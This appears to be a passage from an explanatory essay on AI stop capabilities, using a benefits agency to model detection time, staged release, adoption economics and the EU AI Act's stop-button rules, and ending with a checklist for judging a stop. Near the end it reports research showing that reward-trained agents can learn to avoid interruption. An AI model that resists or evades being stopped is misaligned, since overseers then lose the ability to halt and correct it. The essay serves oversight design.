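The agency could instead spend 10 of its 12 months finding and tracing the fault, 1.9 deciding what to do, and 0.1 (about three days) carrying out the halt. It would then carry out the halt faster than in the earlier split but take longer to decide on it.

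| Change | Time to halt | Wrong refusals prevented | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1,200 | |
| Instant switch | 11.9 months | 1,210 | +10 |
| Decision time halved | 11.05 months | 1,295 | +95 |
| Detection and tracing time halved | 7 months | 1,700 | +500 |
| No means of stopping | Never | 0 | −1,200 |

The instant switch is the better buy only if halving the detection time costs more than 50 times as much as the switch. The three improvements rank in the same order when the flow grows. If the flow starts at 100 a month and doubles every six months, they prevent about 40, 360 and 1,520 refusals.

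### Having a stop and making it faster

A halt that takes three days to carry out prevents 1,200 wrong refusals. An instant halt would prevent only 10 more, and one that took two months would still prevent 1,010. An agency that has no way to stop its system should therefore get one, even if it is slow.

Reliability matters more than speed here. If the switch fails one time in ten, making it fully reliable would prevent 120 refusals on average, twelve times as many as making it instant would. The agency should test the switch it has before paying for a faster one.

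Stopping quickly matters much more when the harm happens quickly. Knight Capital's router caused the damage in 45 minutes, so a halt that took three days would have prevented none of it.

The 1,200 prevented refusals also can't be credited to the switch alone. The switch would prevent none if nobody noticed the fault before month 24, and without a switch, early detection could help people appeal sooner but wouldn't prevent any refusals. Each makes the other more valuable, so with detection time halved, the switch prevents 1,700 refusals instead of 1,200. An analyst who valued each separately and added the results would count the same refusals twice.

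Perez describes a case in which a faster stop button would not have helped, because people didn't press the working one they had. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, which anyone was allowed to press. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

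### When a slower release helps

An agency can also limit the harm by exposing fewer people to the system while checking it for faults. How well this works depends on how the agency finds those faults.

Suppose a fault takes six months to find however many applicants the system handles, perhaps because an auditor visits twice a year, and the agency needs another month to react. A full release causes 100 wrong refusals a month for seven months, or 700 in total. A release to 10% of applicants causes 70.

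Now suppose instead that people notice the fault only after 50 wrong refusals. A full release reaches 50 in half a month and makes another 100 while the agency reacts, for a total of 150. The 10% release takes five months to reach 50 and makes another 10 in the month after that, for a total of 60. If s is the share of applicants in the release, T the fixed detection time, R the reaction time and N the number of cases needed, the stock at the halt is:

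- s × f × (T + R) if detection takes a fixed time
- N + s × f × R if detection takes a fixed number of cases

In the second formula, a smaller release reduces only the harm done during the reaction time. It can't bring the stock at the halt below N.

A smaller release also delays the benefits if the system turns out to be sound. The next table uses the earlier figure of 60 units of benefit a month at full scale and ignores transition costs. It assumes the agency moves to a full release once enough time has passed to reveal a fault.

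| | Detection takes six months | Detection takes 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the halt, full release | 700 | 150 |
| Stock at the halt, 10% release | 70 | 60 |
| Benefit lost by starting at 10% if the system is sound | 324 | 270 |
| Net harm avoided by starting at 10% if it is faulty | 252 | 36 |
| Starting at 10% is better if the chance of a fault exceeds | 0.56 | 0.88 |

When detection depends on the number of cases, a slow start is rarely worth the wait and can achieve nothing. If the agency expands the release after three months because no one has complained, the system has already made 30 wrong refusals. The 20 more needed for detection arrive within a week, and the agency then takes a month to react while the system runs at full scale. The stock at the halt is 150, the same as if the agency had released the system to everyone on the first day. A 1% release would be a worse test,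 because it would need 50 months to produce 50 cases and the system is due to run for only 24.

A small release is more useful if the agency checks decisions more closely during it. Caseworkers could recheck every refusal in the 10% group, which they don't have time to do for everyone. If they then needed only five wrong refusals to recognise the fault, the stock at the halt would be 15.

The same trade-off exists on railways. Perez points out that no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can keep that distance safe. Similarly, an agency that needs at least a month to react can still limit how many people its system affects in that time.

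### Two economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists disagree about slow adoption for much the same reason. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour a gradual start. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, the damage starts at a random date and affects every sector still using the technology, in proportion to how capable it has become. Every sector would then prefer to switch back, but some can't. Their example is a school system that may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

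People in this model learn about the danger just by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. A sector should adopt it only if:

gain this year > p × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing danger appears, and η is the chance that the sector can't go back. The loss if stuck is the total loss over all later years, discounted to the present.

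Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which p starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. An early adopter therefore has about a 0.5% chance each year of getting stuck with a dangerous technology. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

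Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster improvement also makes the eventual damage larger, and when the benefits will keep growing for a very long time, a delay of a few years sacrifices little by comparison. The exact figures may not be reliable, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are.

The formula also shows how being able to go back to the old technology allows faster adoption. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, it gives full adoption after about 43 years when η, the chance that a sector can't go back, is 50%, and after about 15 years when η is 5%. If η were zero, each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. An off switch isn't enough to lower η, because an agency that has let its caseworkers go can't return to its old way of working even if it can turn its system off.

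In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about harm by using AI. His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of that period equals the level of adoption, from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

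Suppose that the planner can reverse the decision. Let b be the benefit in each period, f the damage if AI is harmful, and w the weight the planner gives to the second period compared with the first. Full adoption in the first period is worth:

(b − p × f) + w × (1 − p) × b

The first part is the expected result of the trial. The second is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless, because the planner stops otherwise. Setting the total to zero gives a break-even p of (1 + w)b / (f + wb). The threshold printed in the January 2024 draft has a sign error. With b at 60, f at 100 and w at 0.9, the break-even is 0.74, compared with 0.60 without learning. A planner who thinks AI is probably harmful may still be right to try it, provided stopping is possible.

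If adoption is irreversible, the planner in Gans's model is more cautious in some cases, and less cautious in others, than if there were nothing to learn. With the same figures, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 50% adopts at 78% instead of fully. One who puts it at 62% adopts at 46% to find out more, instead of not adopting at all.

The table gives Gans's comparison of the two kinds of learning. "Optimistic" means that the planner expects AI to do more good than harm.

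| | Planner can go back | Planner can't go back |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| People learn without using AI | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The advice differs because waiting produces information in Acemoglu and Lensman's model but not in Gans's. The same difference appeared in the agency example, where finding the fault took either six months or 50 cases. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and they suggest future work on experiments in a few sectors.

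The right assumption depends on the fault. Gans expects tests before release to work well where test conditions match real use, as they often do for medicines and buildings, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. The agency could rerun a thousand old applications and find out within days whether the system misreads incomes, without refusing anyone. Rerunning old applications would not reveal that some applicants give up when they see the new online form. The agency should test for everything it can before release, then use a small release to look for faults those tests can't detect.

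Neither model includes the time it takes to stop. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that can switch back does so the moment the danger appears and suffers no damage. In Gans's model, the planner finds out at the end of a period and stops at once. The agency can switch back too, but when it needs seven months to find a fault and react, a full release still leads to 700 wrong refusals. That delay is a reason to start small even when a system is fully reversible.

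### Repair prepared in advance

Preparing for repair makes no difference in the first table, which counts refusals, but it matters a great deal if the agency counts months without benefit.

Suppose, as in the earlier queue example, that the appeals office starts work once the system has stopped and clears 40 cases a month. With a halt at month 12, applicants together go without their benefit for 7,200 months before the halt and 18,000 after it. Now suppose the agency had stored the data behind every refusal from the first day, so that staff could rerun the cases in batches and clear 400 a month.

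| Change | Total months without benefit | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25,200 | |
| Instant switch | 24,782 | 418 |
| Decision time halved | 21,368 | 3,832 |
| Repair ten times as fast | 9,000 | 16,200 |
| Detection and tracing time halved | 8,575 | 16,625 |
| Both of the last two | 3,063 | 22,138 |
| No means of stopping | 100,800 | −75,600 |

Faster repair saves almost as much as halving the detection time, and may be much cheaper, since the agency only has to keep data it already has. Doing both saves less than the sum of the two savings, because a shorter queue leaves less for faster repair to improve.

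An office that can clear 400 cases a month could start before the halt. If it started at month 10, when staff had traced the fault, it would clear the backlog by about month 13 even with the system still running, and could then overturn new refusals as they came in. Fast repair can therefore partly replace a halt if people can fully undo the harm. But it can't bring back a lost home, and the agency would have to keep paying staff to correct the errors of a system it already knew to be faulty.

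Gans treats preparation of this kind as insurance. It reduces any harm from a trial, but it also makes the trial's lessons less valuable because less harm is left to avoid. One of his examples is a library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, as a defence against AI forgeries of the past. Like the agency's stored files, it works only if somebody creates it early enough.

### The EU's stop button

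Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement for a stop capability. Three of the seven requirements, including the one in the EU's AI Act, apply to stopping a system in operation.

Article 14 of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must supply it in a form that lets human overseers do several things "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point 4(e), these include intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

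This is the most valuable item in the first table for the agency because it makes the difference between 1,200 and zero. The system also has to stop in a safe state, because a button that cut the power while it was writing to the benefit records could damage files that staff would need for repairs.

The article does less about detection, where the agency loses most of its time. Point 4(a) requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and notice anomalies, but sets no time limit for doing so. An overseer who watched refusals one at a time might never see a pattern that was obvious once somebody pooled the complaints from five districts. Under point 4(d), overseers must also be able to override or reverse individual outputs. That helps with repair, but only in cases somebody recognises as wrong.

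The EU AI Act partly covers the authority to stop a system. According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority. Perez adds that Article 26(5) obliges that organisation to suspend the system if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, which is a much lower standard than proof. But he objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence it should rest on, or when the system may restart. The agency could therefore have a stop capability that complies with the Act, and its managers could still spend 1.9 months arguing about who may use it.

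No public authority can use these two provisions to stop the system itself. The EU's AI Office can find an operator in breach of the Act, but that process is too slow to replace a stop by the agency. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Office must first present preliminary findings and then give the operator a reasonable period to comply.

The EU postponed the requirement in July 2026, days before it was due to take effect, because technical standards were late and some countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

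Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Suppose the agency's system counts as high-risk under Annex III, starts in January 2027 and keeps the same design. Its 24 months would end about a year and a half before the law required a stop button, so the agency would have to ask for one in the contract.

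### The value of a stop before anyone uses it

A stop capability can be valuable even if the system turns out to be sound and nobody ever stops it, because it can make an otherwise unacceptable launch worthwhile.

Suppose again that the agency needs six months to find a fault and one to react. Over 24 months, a sound system produces 24 × 60 = 1,440 units of benefit. A faulty one that nobody can stop does 24 × 40 = 960 units of harm, so launching makes sense only if the chance of a fault is below 0.60. If the agency can stop the system after seven months, a faulty one does only 280 units of harm, and launching is worthwhile up to a chance of 0.84. If the agency also starts with 10% of applicants, the limit rises to about 0.98.

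If the chance of a fault is 70%, the agency wouldn't launch the system without a stop. With a stop, a full release is worth 236 units on average, and a release that starts at 10% is worth 315. Some of that value comes from the 30% of cases in which the agency never uses the stop.

The drawback of having a stop is that the agency launches a system it would otherwise have held back, and with a full release it can expect to make 0.7 × 700 = 490 wrong refusals instead of none. The total is positive only because other applicants benefit, and the people refused might reasonably object to that. Starting with a 10% release reduces the expected number of wrong refusals to 49, which is a good reason to prefer it.

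The other source of a stop capability's value is deterrence. Suppose the supplier earns $50,000 a month and would lose $600,000 if the agency halted the system at month 12. Extra testing that cut the chance of a fault from 20% to 10% would then be worth $60,000 to the supplier. If the agency couldn't stop the system or withhold the fee, the supplier would have little reason beyond its reputation to do the testing. By prompting this testing, the threat of a halt could reduce the expected number of wrong refusals before month 12 from 240 to 120, even though a halt at month 12 would come too late to prevent any of them.

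The threat has to be believable. In the earlier example without a fallback, a halt after month 16 cost more than it was worth, and a supplier that knew this would have less to fear. The threat can also backfire, because a supplier that loses its fee when a fault is discovered gains $50,000 for every month it hides one. The contract should therefore penalize a concealed fault much more heavily than one the supplier reports.

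Practising a halt on an AI agent that learns from experience could make a real halt less likely to work. Perez cites work by the AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who found that an agent trained by rewards can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them, depending on the learning algorithm.

### A checklist for a claimed stop capability

A stop that doesn't work in practice can be worse than none, because an organisation may take risks relying on it. At a 70% chance of a fault, a full release is worth 236 units if the stop works and −240 if it doesn't, compared with zero for not launching.

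A claim about speed answers very little. If a stop works 90% of the time and prevents only 68 of the 100 wrong refusals a month, as the full shutdown did earlier, a halt at month 12 prevents 1,200 × 0.9 × 0.68, or about 734. Making it instant would hardly change that. Anyone assessing a stop capability should ask for evidence on these questions:

1. What does it stop? Ask for a list of every route by which the system can do harm, including copies, queued tasks, stored passwords and other companies' services, with the routes that would stay open marked.
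2. Has anyone tried it? A dated test on the live system counts for much more than a diagram. If the system has changed since then, somebody should repeat the test.
3. What would prompt someone to use it? There should be a written threshold, such as a complaint score, and a named person who receives the alarm.
4. Who may order the halt, and can they do so at night or against the supplier's wishes? Ask to see the document that gives them the authority.
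5. How long does each stage take, from the first harm to the end of the last harmful operation? Look for times from real incidents or unannounced drills.
6. Can the organisation stop only the harmful part? If not, people may hesitate to use the stop because it would also cut off everyone who benefits.
7. What state does the halt leave things in? Half-finished payments, running machinery and damaged records all need an answer.
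8. How will the work get done in the meantime, and for how long? A fallback that kept up for two weeks may not keep up for a year.
9. Can people still repair the earlier damage? The halt must preserve the records they need, and somebody must have the staff to use them.
10. Who decides when the system may restart, and on what evidence? The person who loses money while it is off shouldn't decide alone.
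11. What happens if the stop fails? There should be a second way to cut the system off that doesn't rely on the same software, the same supplier or the system's cooperation.
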